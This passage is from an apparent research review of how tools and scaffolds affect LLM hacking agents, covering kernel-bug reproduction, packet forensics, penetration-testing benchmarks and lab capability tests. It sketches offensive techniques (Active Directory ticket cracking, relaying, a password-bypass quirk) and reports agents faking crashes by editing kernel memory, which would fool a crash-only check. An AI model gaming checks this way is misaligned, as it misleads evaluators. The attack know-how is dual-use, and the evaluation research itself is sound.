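Codex's gain of 3 points is well within this range, and so is the debugger's 1-point effect on Codex Max. The loss of 10 points is slightly outside it. Pu and colleagues used a test that treats the two conditions as if they involved different flaws, which makes it less sensitive than a flaw-by-flaw comparison. The totals don't show how many outcomes changed. If 18 had changed here too, the split would have been 14 losses to 4 gains, with a p-value of about 0.03. With 22 or more changes, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

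The first run may also have been lucky. Against the average of the two full runs, the loss is 8 points. The utilities may help Codex Max somewhat, but one borderline result among eight comparisons is too weak to establish that. The interaction effect, +13 points in favour of the stronger model, is even less certain, with a margin of error of about ±20 points if the groups are treated as independent.

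The patch's written description, a few sentences about the flaw, helped the agents more, and more clearly, than the debugger did. Without it, Codex Max's score fell by 17 points and Codex's by 11, even though the agents still had the changed code and every tool. In a flaw-by-flaw comparison based on the paper's data, Codex Max reproduced 23 flaws only with the description and 6 only without it (p ≈ 0.002). For Codex, the counts were 18 and 7 (p ≈ 0.04).

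### How agents work around a missing tool

Removing the utilities changed the overall scores little, but the agents worked very differently. With all tools available, 31 of Codex Max's 56 successful programs used command-line utilities. After the removal, only 2 of 46 did. The agents wrote the necessary system and library calls themselves, so they read more of the kernel's source code and typed fewer commands on the virtual machine.

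In one case, an agent with all its tools wrote a program that sent the kernel a badly formed message, which never reached the intended part of the kernel. The agent then triggered the flaw with a utility that builds such messages correctly. Without the utility, it made the same kind of attempt, found its mistake by reading the source code that sorts incoming messages, and corrected the program, so the utility had saved work that the model could do itself.

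The agents, however, found no replacement for the debugger. They occasionally tried other ways of observing the kernel from inside, but these were disabled. Without the debugger, Codex Max still lost only one point, and Codex lost none.

This would be hard to guess from the agents' behaviour. When they had the debugger, they made more than 20 debugging calls per flaw on average, and set breakpoints for 62 flaws with Codex Max and 60 with Codex. The paper's counts also allow a comparison of runs that used breakpoints with runs that didn't:

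| Model and instructions | Success rate with breakpoints | Success rate without breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, full instructions | 63% (38 of 60) | 23% (9 of 40) |
| Codex Max, full instructions | 53% (33 of 62) | 61% (23 of 38) |
| Codex, simpler instructions | 11% (1 of 9) | 49% (45 of 91) |
| Codex Max, simpler instructions | 24% (5 of 21) | 57% (45 of 79) |

Codex reproduced 47 flaws with the debugger and 47 without it. The debugger appears to nearly triple Codex's chance of success in the first row and to do harm in the bottom two, but neither effect is believable.

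The instructions largely explain the reversal. The full version instructed the agent to form hypotheses and check them against evidence, so it set breakpoints even when its program was already on the right track. The simpler version omitted this advice, and the agent used the debugger mostly on flaws it struggled with. In both cases, the agent's use of the tool depended on how the attempt was going. Usage logs therefore can't show whether a tool causes success, so ablations are necessary.

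Pu and colleagues examined ten of Codex Max's successes to see what the debugger had contributed. The agents used it mainly to confirm that their program reached the relevant code or changed the expected values, and they rarely made substantial corrections to the program based on the results. In the failed runs where Codex Max set breakpoints, the kernel always reached at least one of them, so getting to the right part of the code was seldom the obstacle. The researchers also studied 13 flaws that the agents did not reproduce in any condition, and attributed 8 of these failures to a wrong or incomplete analysis of the flaw's cause.

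A debugger can also produce false successes. In four cases, agents used GDB to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which caused a crash without triggering the flaw. The researchers counted these as failures, but an automatic check that only looked for a crash would have counted them as successes.

These results may not apply to other uses of debuggers. The agents had the kernel's complete source code, and the test kernels had a built-in detector that reports memory errors as they happen. Both supply information that an analyst might otherwise need a debugger to get. A debugger could matter much more to someone studying a compiled program with neither its source code nor such a detector. The experiment also did not test a plain shell, because the agent without a debugger still had its code browser and virtual machine controls.

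The researchers also compared their agent with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that uses no language model. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs until one causes a crash, and SyzDirect steers those inputs towards the code that a patch changed. Codex Max reproduced 57 (67%) of 85 older flaws from SyzDirect's 100-flaw test set. SyzDirect's developers had reported 42 successes on the full 100, counting a flaw if any of ten runs triggered it. Even if all 42 were among the 85, SyzDirect's rate on those 85 would be 49%.

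The language model therefore added something that a specialised automatic tool lacked, unless it had memorised published solutions to these older flaws. Memorisation probably wasn't decisive, at least in the main experiment, where Codex Max succeeded on 59% of flaws patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a difference that could be chance. The comparison with SyzDirect still doesn't fully test the model's contribution, because SyzDirect did not use the agent's tools.

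### Packet captures that are too long to read

Wireshark, like a decompiler, gives a model evidence in a form it can read. The main difficulty is length, because a single visit to a web page can produce hundreds of packets. For *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 attacks on server software at the Politecnico di Torino. The smallest recording has 12 packets, and the largest has 9,978 packets and 25.5 megabytes of data.

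Even a list of the packets without their contents can be too long for a model to read. If each packet takes one line of about 40 tokens (an invented but plausible figure), the list for the largest capture needs about 400,000 tokens, and GPT-4o can read 128,000 at once. The contents would take millions, so newer models with windows of a million tokens could read the list but not everything in the packets. These captures are also unusually tidy, because the researchers kept only the traffic between the attacker and the service.

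Filtering reduces how much traffic an agent has to read. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to a software framework for security agents, describes how tshark, the text version of Wireshark, can select packets by protocol, address or port. It can also list the conversations between machines and join the packets of one conversation into continuous text. An agent that suspects a web attack can then read only the web requests. Unlike decompiling, decoding packets with tshark requires little guesswork, because protocols specify what each field means. But the agent has to know what to look for, and a slightly wrong filter can hide the evidence.

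The agents in De Santis and colleagues' experiment had a much weaker version of this ability. Their packet reader was a small wrapper around tshark that took a packet number and returned that packet's contents. They could also use a tool to search the web for known vulnerabilities. The agents had to name the service under attack, identify the vulnerability by its CVE number, and judge whether the service was vulnerable and whether the attack had succeeded.

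All three agent designs used GPT-4o and the same tools but organised their reasoning differently. The simplest design did best on three of the four questions, naming the right service in 42.3% of cases and the right CVE in 14.3%. A design that summarised its progress at every step ran out of context in 4.5 cases on average, compared with 1.5.

The agents were also bad at judging whether the attack had succeeded. They were right in only 13.3% to 23.5% of cases, depending on the design. Since 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded, a script that always answered "yes" would have scored 75%. The agents may have scored low partly because they reported an attack as unsuccessful when they hadn't found enough evidence, as a later study found a similar agent tended to do. The benchmark also counts an investigation as wrong if it stops early.

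The packet reader caused some of the problems. Fumero (2025), in *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of LLM-based Agents for Forensic Analysis*, rebuilt the simplest agent and found that it often requested packet numbers at random, because the list it started from didn't show the addresses of the machines involved. With GPT-4o, the agent could not begin investigating 2 of the 20 captures because the list was longer than the context window.

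### Three ways to give an agent Wireshark

*CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Fumero and colleagues' earlier system, compares three agent designs. They share the same instructions, memory system and web search, and differ mainly in how the agent accesses the network traffic. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of packet tools.

| Design | What the main agent receives | How it examines the traffic |
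|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One line about every packet | Opens packets one at a time |
| Tshark expert | A list of conversations between machines | Asks a second agent, which writes and runs tshark commands |
| Flow reporter | A written report on the conversations | Relies on a second agent that has already read them |

The second design is the most flexible because it gives access to nearly everything tshark can do. Fumero added the expert because GPT-4o made many errors when it wrote tshark commands itself, leaving out arguments or getting the syntax wrong. The expert is in effect an execution layer with its own language model, and it can search the official manual, run a command, read the error message and try again.

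The third design removes most of these choices. Ordinary code extracts the text of every unencrypted conversation, and the second agent writes a report on the services involved, any suspicious activity and signs of success. The main agent reads the report, never opening the capture itself, and searches the web for a matching vulnerability.

This design still has to fit long conversations into a limited number of tokens. If conversation $i$ contains $t_i$ tokens and the total budget is $B$, its share is

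$$\min\left(t_i,\; B \times \frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{t_j}}\right)$$

Suppose a capture has one conversation of 10,000 tokens and another of 1,000,000, and the budget is 110,000. Shares are proportional to the square roots of the lengths, which are 100 and 1,000, so the short conversation gets 10,000 tokens and the long one 100,000. The second agent therefore reads all of the short conversation. If the shares were proportional to length, it would see only about 1,100 tokens of it, and a brief attack could easily go unnoticed next to a large download. The researchers expect the most useful evidence at the start and end of a conversation, so half of each share comes from the start and half from the end, and the agent can miss evidence in the middle of a long conversation.

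Fumero and colleagues conclude that the simple sequence works better than the design in which the main agent keeps sending requests to an expert, even though that design gives more flexible access to Wireshark. The main agent's requests could be too broad, and the vague answers led to more requests. Similarly, in the reverse-engineering experiments, Gemma did far better with the whole program in its prompt than with tools for fetching the code.

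CyberSleuth identified the correct CVE 68% of the time, compared with 14% for the best agent from CFA-Bench. Better packet access can explain only part of this gain. The single-agent design kept the old packet reader, and its new memory and web search alone added 14 points with GPT-4o. The other 40 points came with the changes in packet access, but the later designs also added a second agent to interpret the traffic. The researchers also tried six language models, so the choice of model may account for some of the gain.

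CyberSleuth's developers chose its design using the original 20 attacks, so they then tested it on ten new ones that used flaws disclosed in 2025. It handled 80% of these correctly. This is a fair way to avoid an inflated score, but the ten attacks involve only five flaws, and the largest new capture has 135 packets. The test shows that the agent can recognise flaws newer than its training data, with the help of a web search. It provides almost no evidence of how well the agent handles long captures, which are the reason its design rations tokens.

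A separate trial used ten longer captures, of roughly 5,000 to 39,000 packets each, from computers infected with malware. The researchers changed only the instructions and report that CyberSleuth extracted details of the victims and signs of the infection. They describe the trial as a test of whether the design carries over to another task, not as a comparison of tools.

No study seems to have cleanly isolated Wireshark's effect by having the same agent investigate the same captures with and without it. Every agent in CFA-Bench had the same packet reader, and all three CyberSleuth designs depend on tshark. Turtayev and colleagues unintentionally came closest, because their agent solved three fewer CTF tasks without a set of added programs that included tshark. But that set included many other programs, and only 12 of the 85 tasks were forensic.

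An experiment should separate the value of the capture from the value of the program that reads it. The capture is clearly valuable, since Fumero and colleagues found explicit traces of the attack in the server's own logs for only 9 of their 30 incidents, but found clear evidence in the captures for all 30. An agent with a plain shell might still read a capture by writing its own decoder, as the kernel agents wrote their own system calls. Writing one would probably be manageable for a short exchange of unencrypted web requests and much harder for thousands of packets in several protocols, so the experiment should include captures of very different lengths.

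## Comparisons of complete agents and studies of why they fail

Most published comparisons test several complete agents on the same tasks instead of adding or removing one tool. Each agent has its own prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules, so a difference in scores could come from any of them. Transcripts of failed attempts help explain the scores by showing whether an agent lacked a tool, misused one, or had everything it needed but lost track of the task.

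Deng and colleagues compared five penetration-testing agents and examined 200 of their failures. PentestGPT began as an assistant that suggests steps to a human tester and keeps its plan as a tree of tasks. AutoPT is a single agent that moves through a fixed sequence of states. PentestAgent and VulnBot divide the work among several agents, and PentestAgent also looks up reference material. Cochise specialises in Windows networks.

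The benchmarks differ mainly in the length of the attacks. XBOW has 104 web security puzzles, which typically take one to three steps. The second benchmark has 13 practice machines from the training sites Hack The Box and VulnHub, and the agent has to scan each machine and work up to full control of it. GOAD is a simulated company network of five Windows hosts, where a successful attack chains five to ten steps.

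| Agent | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | 13 machines, GPT-4o | 13 machines, GPT-5 | GOAD (5 hosts), GPT-4o | GOAD (5 hosts), GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each figure is the best of three trials. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 6 to 15 points on XBOW, about as much as the gap between the best and worst agents. VulnBot scored highest with GPT-4o but gained the least from GPT-5, and PentestAgent overtook VulnBot.

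### Why 200 attempts failed

Two researchers sorted 40 failures from each agent by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had already found | 18% |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Misjudged the balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Completed single steps but failed to join them up | 12% |

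The top two rows, 42% of the total, cover failures caused by gaps in tools or knowledge. In these attempts the agent typically described the right attack and then issued a malformed command. The other 58% are failures of planning or memory, which happened after the agent had used its tools successfully in the same attempt.

These totals depend on which tasks the failures came from. On XBOW, 68% of failures were tool or knowledge gaps, while on GOAD 79% were failures of planning or memory. XBOW makes up about 85% of the tasks. If it had also supplied 85% of the sampled failures, tool and knowledge gaps would have made up at least 58% of the sample, even with none from the other two benchmarks. The sample must therefore overrepresent failures from the longer attacks, so the 42–58 split is weak evidence about agents in general.

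The researchers tested their diagnosis by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The agent was otherwise unchanged, so the increase is a proper measurement of tool uplift. Its margin of error is about ±13 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples, but probably smaller because both used the same tasks.

The gain is much smaller than the failure categories would suggest. PentestGPT failed 73% of the tasks before the change. If better tooling could have fixed 68% of those failures, it could have added about 50 percentage points, but the documentation added 11. Some tasks may have needed an extra program instead of instructions. An agent that gets past a malformed command can also hit a later obstacle that the original transcript could not have shown. The share of failures that involve a tool is therefore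 an upper limit on what better tools would fix, and the true figure is probably well below that share.

An earlier study, *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems in six older systems. GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three specialised agents issued malformed commands, repeated steps and lost context. All six also scored zero on tasks that required them to intercept traffic in transit between two machines. This failure has little to do with tool knowledge or planning. An agent reads text, decides, and acts some seconds later, which is too slow for events that last a fraction of a second.

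That zero is not clear-cut, however. Some of the targets had protections against the attacks the models chose, so a faster agent would have failed in the same way. For example, the models tried to redirect traffic on networks with fixed address tables, and to read encrypted connections without a certificate that the other machine would trust.

### PentestGPT v2, one component at a time

Deng and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a new agent, PentestGPT v2, with three main components. The tool layer provides 38 security tools, including Metasploit, as typed functions. It also includes ready-made sequences of steps and a searchable store of documentation, known vulnerabilities and attack playbooks. The planner estimates how difficult each line of attack is. The memory component stores discovered machines, passwords and open sessions in a database outside the model's context.

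The planner calculates difficulty as

$$D = 0.3\,H + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

$H$ is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled against the agent's other options, $E$ is the strength of the evidence, $C$ is the share of the context window in use, and $S$ is the success rate so far. All four run from 0 to 1. If a line of attack looks long ($H = 0.8$), rests on moderate evidence ($E = 0.5$), and has mostly failed ($S = 0.2$), and 30% of the context window is in use ($C = 0.3$), its difficulty is 0.61. The agent gathers more information when the difficulty is above 0.6, attacks when it is below 0.3, and prompts the model to choose when it is in between. It abandons a line of attack if the difficulty is still above 0.8 after three attempts.

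The researchers began with GPT-5.2 in its extended-reasoning mode and a plain shell, then added the components in turn:

| Configuration | XBOW | 13 machines | GOAD (5 hosts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the tool layer and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the tool layer, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer helped most on XBOW's short web tasks, adding 14 points, and made no measured difference on GOAD. This fits the pattern in the failures. But GOAD has only five hosts, too few to show a small benefit, and the gain on XBOW has a margin of error of about ±13 points if the runs are treated as separate samples.

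The order of the additions matters too, because the tool layer was added to a plain shell, while the memory component was added to an agent that already had everything else. Memory might have added more than 8 points if it had come first, and the tool layer might have added less than 14 if it had come last. The researchers report results for four of the eight possible combinations of the three components.

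The tool layer also combines two kinds of help: more reliable commands and added knowledge. On a practice machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT extracted an administrator's scrambled password and made 47 failed attempts to crack it. PentestGPT v2's planner prompted it to drop that approach after repeated failures. Its knowledge store then supplied the idea for a new approach by returning documentation about a quirk in how the website's programming language compares values. PentestGPT v2 used this quirk to log in without the password.

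Agents can also fail by giving up too early. PentestGPT v2 solved 12 of the 13 machines, and the remaining one used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service correctly but abandoned the only promising route after three failed attempts. Its difficulty score did not distinguish unfamiliar problems from hopeless ones.

PentestGPT v2 scored 85% on XBOW with GPT-5.2, against 61% for the best of four older agents. It made a median of 12 model calls per task, while the older agents averaged 15.6, so making more calls doesn't explain its higher score. But its developers tuned it on a separate set of attempts and ran the others with default settings, which probably widened the gap. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of its success, since it also solved 10 of 13 newly released machines in a live Hack The Box competition in 2025.

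### Cochise and the case for specialised tools

Many organisations manage their Windows computers with Active Directory, a Microsoft system that stores accounts and controls who can use which machine. Attacks on it rely on techniques that are rarely useful elsewhere. An attacker can request encrypted login tickets and guess the passwords behind them offline, or relay one machine's login exchange to another. The tool BloodHound maps which accounts have rights over others, so an attacker can find a route to an administrator.

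Cochise has these techniques built in. On GOAD, it compromised one more host than its best rival with each of the four models that Deng and colleagues tried in the first comparison. The lead is small, but it is unlikely to be an accident because it appeared with all four models. Deng and colleagues argue that better reasoning can't replace such tools, which is plausible because the tools implement complicated Windows protocols that a model would otherwise have to program for itself.

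The ablation of PentestGPT v2 complicates this explanation. Its tool layer includes eight Active Directory tools, among them BloodHound, and playbooks for some of the same techniques, but adding it did not increase the number of hosts compromised on GOAD. GPT-5.2 had already compromised two with a plain shell, as many as Cochise did with GPT-5. The newer model may have known how to use the standard Windows attack programs without special support and needed only better planning and memory to compromise the remaining hosts. Deng and colleagues left Cochise out of their tests with newer models because they considered the comparison uneven, so their data do not show whether it kept its lead.

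Cochise, a scaffold built for one kind of network, solved four of the 13 practice machines with GPT-4o and four with every newer model in the first comparison, while its rivals improved. Such specialisation can evidently keep a better model from solving more machines on another kind of network.

### KaliBench and the skill of writing commands

KaliBench directly measures incorrect syntax, one of the failures that Deng and colleagues found by reading transcripts. To build it, Li and colleagues started with 27,700 model-written pairs of requests and commands. They removed faulty pairs by checking them against the tools' official documentation, running the commands in an isolated Kali system and having people review the doubtful cases. The remaining 8,504 pairs cover 1,642 tools and are split into 5,000 for testing and 3,504 for training.

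Software scores the model's command without running it. It splits the command into the tool's name, options and other values, and compares each part with the reference. It accepts the long and short forms of the same option. This method takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it marks a different command wrong even if that command would do the same job.

| | Request only | With 20 candidate tool names | With the tools' documentation |
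|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, average of 24 open-weight configurations | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Exact command, same average | 22% | 28% | 73% |
| Exact command, GLM-5.2 | 41% | 52% | 75% |
| Exact command, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 40% | 85% |

When given a shortlist of tools, the models nearly always chose the right one, but they were barely better at writing the rest of the command. Documentation more than doubled the share of commands they got exactly right. The models mostly lacked detailed knowledge of particular tools, which is consistent with PentestGPT's improvement when given documentation.

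Commercial models did better when given only the request, though their scores partly reflect refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the exact command for 62% of requests. Claude Opus 5 did so for 44%, but it answered only 73.5% of requests and got 60% of those right. Li and colleagues suspect that the provider's safety restrictions blocked the unanswered requests. The 60% figure is more useful for estimating the model's knowledge, although the unanswered requests may have been harder or easier than average.

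Li and colleagues also trained RedSage, a security model with 8 billion parameters, on their data. They first showed it correct commands, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own commands and receives a reward for each correct part. The reward came from the same text comparison as the test score, so training didn't require running any commands either.

| Exact commands | Request only | With 20 candidate tool names | With the tools' documentation |
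|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage before training | 20% | 26% | 67% |
| After learning from correct commands | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 32% | 37% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, for comparison | 33% | 40% | 85% |

When given only the request, the trained model matched DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. When both models also had the documentation, it was still 15 points behind, and reinforcement learning had undone most of its earlier gain in that setting. Results with documentation matter more for agents, because a model with a shell can usually open a tool's help page. The test also includes every tool from the training data, so the model may have improved partly by memorizing specific tools' options. The results show that a small model can be taught the syntax cheaply, which is useful to anyone who wants to run one privately, but they don't show that the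 model has become a better attacker.

### From correct commands to completed tasks

Some of the same models have also been tested in complete agents. Peng and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3.2, in reasoning mode, inside two agents and ran each of 22 XBOW tasks twice with each agent. They scored 28 of the 44 attempts as solved with one agent and 35 with the other. So a model that wrote the exact Kali command for only a third of requests could still complete most of these web attacks.

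The two results are compatible because the agents seldom needed an unusual Kali tool. Peng and colleagues found that successful runs relied mostly on general programs, such as those for sending web requests or running Python scripts. KaliBench has about three test questions per tool, so an obscure program counts as much as a well-known one. An agent can also retry after an error or choose a program it knows better.

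Good commands don't guarantee success either. Missing tools and incorrect syntax accounted for 26% of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined. A model with perfect syntax would still have forgotten passwords, pursued the wrong lead or failed to connect its steps. KaliBench scores are therefore best read as evidence about one of the skills an agent needs. They should be most predictive for short tasks that need a specialised tool and leave little room for retries.

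### Fifteen agents with the same model

Peng and colleagues provide a good check on Deng and colleagues' results because they tested a much larger group of agents, all with the same model. They ran 13 open-source penetration-testing agents on DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off. They also ran two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with the same model, a short prompt and a Kali terminal. Each success on the 22 web tasks earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130 over two runs.

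| Agent | Points (of 130) | Successful attempts (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI, short prompt | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | 68 | 27 |
| Seven other agents | 27 to 55 | 12 to 23 |
| PentestGPT | 18 | 9 |

Only four of the 13 specialised agents scored more points than the plain coding agents. Three of those four were within one successful attempt of Kimi CLI, as inferred from their points. Only CTFSOLVER had a noticeable lead. It explores a website first, then runs several copies of the same agent to try different attacks at once.

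Adding tools made little difference to the score of an agent called CyberStrike, which got 55 points (23 successes) with 30 tools and 58 points (24 successes) with 115. The agent did use the extra tools. With the full set, specialised security programs made up 20% of its calls on easy tasks and 41% on hard ones, while with the smaller set it wrote more Python instead. The kernel agents that lost their command-line utilities adapted in much the same way. In both experiments, how heavily an agent used a tool was a poor guide to how much the tool helped.

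Stored knowledge was as likely to lower an agent's score as to raise it. When the researchers removed the knowledge bases from six agents, four scored higher and two lower. Most changes were no larger than seven points, or one or two successes on the harder tasks, and several agents rarely used their knowledge base. Cruiser's 15-point gain without its knowledge base is harder to dismiss. The knowledge base contained example passwords, and the agent kept trying similar ones on login pages where they didn't work.

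Stored knowledge did help CTFSOLVER on a task built around a published vulnerability. The agent runs prepared test scripts on every page it finds, without the model having to call them. Removing the scripts lowered its score by four points because it lost its two successes on that task. Its total score on the other 21 tasks was the same with or without them. This is about the clearest measurement of an exploit library's value in these studies, though it covers only one task.

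The transcripts confirm how important memory is. One agent compressed its history after only 6,400 tokens and another kept just the last ten messages, and both lost early clues and repeated themselves. Peng and colleagues also found that eight of the 13 agents mistook other text for the flag on at least one task, which can end an attempt before the agent has succeeded. The categories in the other study don't capture this problem.

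### Do the advantages of a good scaffold fade?

Deng and colleagues argue that most agent designs make up for temporary weaknesses in models, so the designs' advantages shrink as models improve. For example, multi-agent systems help models that can't follow complicated instructions, and stored documentation helps models that lack information about the tools. Their main evidence is that the relative spread of XBOW scores roughly halved between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the absolute spread fell only from 12 points to 9.

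Deng and colleagues' own later results show no further convergence. The table covers the four older agents that they tested with every model:

| Model | Lowest and highest XBOW scores | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 12 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 9 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43–52% | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50–61% | 11 | 22% |
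| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–54% | 10 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 51–60% | 9 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38–46% | 8 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, extended reasoning | 45–54% | 9 | 20% |

On the 13 practice machines, the researchers report that the gap between agents narrowed from two machines to one. This figure leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four machines while the others rose to seven or eight. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. Excluding Cochise could be reasonable because it was designed for other targets, but even then the gap among the other four agents narrowed by only one machine.

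The plain-shell result in the PentestGPT v2 ablation better supports the paper's argument. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning solved 54% of the XBOW tasks from a plain shell, while the four older agents scored between 50% and 61% with the same model. Two of them did worse than the shell, and the best did only seven points better, so most of the design work in these agents added very little with GPT-5.2. But the paper doesn't report a plain-shell score for GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the agents' advantage faded or never existed.

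Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, ran a similar comparison with four open-weight models. They tested a minimal agent and two specialised agents on four sets of tasks, ranging from CTFs to real vulnerabilities. With four attempts per task, the better of the two specialised agents beat the minimal agent in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task set and lost in the other five. Its lead averaged about one point but ranged from 15 points ahead to 18 behind, so the choice of scaffold mattered a great deal for some combinations.

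Scaffolds can also improve results a lot when they fit the task. CyberEvolver starts from the minimal agent, reads the transcript of each failed attempt and rewrites its own prompts, output filters and stored skills before retrying the same target. With the same limit of 16 attempts per task, it solved an average of 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the unchanged agent, whose attempts were independent. However, CyberEvolver made additional model calls to diagnose its failures. Its later attempts also used information about the target from earlier ones, which may account for much of the gain.

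PentestGPT v2 is a counterexample to any general claim that scaffolds are losing their value. It led the best older agent on XBOW by 24 to 31 points across the three newest models, a far wider gap than any with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues would reply that its planner deals with lasting difficulties, but the tool layer produced the largest single gain on XBOW with one of the strongest models they tested. That layer provides typed functions and stored documentation, the kind of help they expect to become unnecessary.

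Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a scaffold's advantage depends less on how strong a model is than on how well the two fit together. They ran two of their best agents with five models:

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | +7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 91 | 68 | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 | 77 | +11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
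| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | +19 |

The gap is small for the best model, as the fading argument predicts, but it reverses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and is large for GPT-5.2. The transcripts suggest that the agents' stopping rules explain these results. XBow-Comp ends an attempt whenever the model replies without calling a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds. CTFSOLVER gives each attack a short limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of rounds on at least one task after finding the flaw. A small change to either rule might alter the ranking without making any model or tool more capable.

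### What whole-agent comparisons leave mixed together

Agents with the same name can have different components. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT solved 53% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-5.2, while Peng and colleagues' version succeeded in 9 of 44 attempts, or 20%, with DeepSeek-V3.2. Peng and colleagues used a different model, a subset of the tasks, and an outside developer's modification of PentestGPT that runs without a human. Any of these could explain the difference in results.

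Developers also put different amounts of effort into their agents. Some of those that Peng and colleagues tested came from competition teams and had faulty code, including a memory function that the developers wrote but never connected. A low score for a multi-agent system with such a fault is hardly any evidence about multi-agent systems in general.

Tinyctfer comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it is built on Claude Code, which is also one of the two plain coding agents. Each succeeded in 27 attempts, but they behaved differently. Tinyctfer's rules require the model to test each attack by writing a Python script, while plain Claude Code can send a request from the terminal and read the reply at once. On one task, Tinyctfer recorded only that the website had blocked its attempt. Plain Claude Code kept the website's full reply, which named the forbidden character, and then adjusted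 its attack. But Tinyctfer also has different prompts and a tool for taking notes, and these may have helped on other tasks. Measuring the effect of the Python rule would require rerunning the same 22 tasks on Tinyctfer with only that rule removed.

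## How laboratories and institutes set up capability tests

AI companies and government institutes test models' hacking skills to decide what safeguards the models need. They want to know how much a skilled person could achieve by misusing a model, so they often test with generous resources and few restrictions. AISI gives its agents attack tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In some tests it also allows open internet access and turns off the filters that developers use to block misuse. Ordinary customers can't get this combination, so a high score doesn't mean the public version of a model would help them as much.

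### What testers disclose

AISI has two main kinds of cyber test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks are CTFs, and the best-known range is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI's own posts and McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give these conditions:

| | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
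| Tools | Not listed | Kali Linux and additional cyber tools |
| Scaffold | Simple agent loop | Simple agent loop |
| When the context fills up | A summary replaces older text (in high-budget runs) | A summary replaces older text |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million for tracking trends, 50 million for finding limits | Up to 100 million |
| Attempts | Usually 5 per task | Usually 10 per model |
| Internet access | Available in at least some tests | Open as standard on ranges until July 2026 |

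AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit because, together with the simple scaffold, it makes results comparable over time, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This setup understates what the newest models can do, but without the limit, they solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI can't calculate how their success declines with task length.

Developers disclose less, at least on public benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources, including model cards, papers, leaderboards and release posts, that report results on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Of these sources, 69% gave no token budget, 56% didn't give the number of attempts per task, and 93% gave no limit on turns. The benchmark closest to a cyber test is Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents do jobs from a command line. For releases up to spring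 2026, the survey found:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Token budget | 1 million for Mythos Preview, undisclosed for the others | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Time limit | The benchmark's own limits | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Answers allowed per attempt | 1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
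| Attempts per task | 5 for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, 5 to 15 for Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

This is only indirect evidence about cyber, because companies may document their own security tests better. Anthropic, for example, reported giving Sonnet 4.5 a Kali shell and five attempts at the Equifax simulation. The survey also didn't record which tools the agents had or whether they could reach the internet, and both can determine the outcome of a cyber test.

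### From a score to a safety threshold

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. The highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cyber. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

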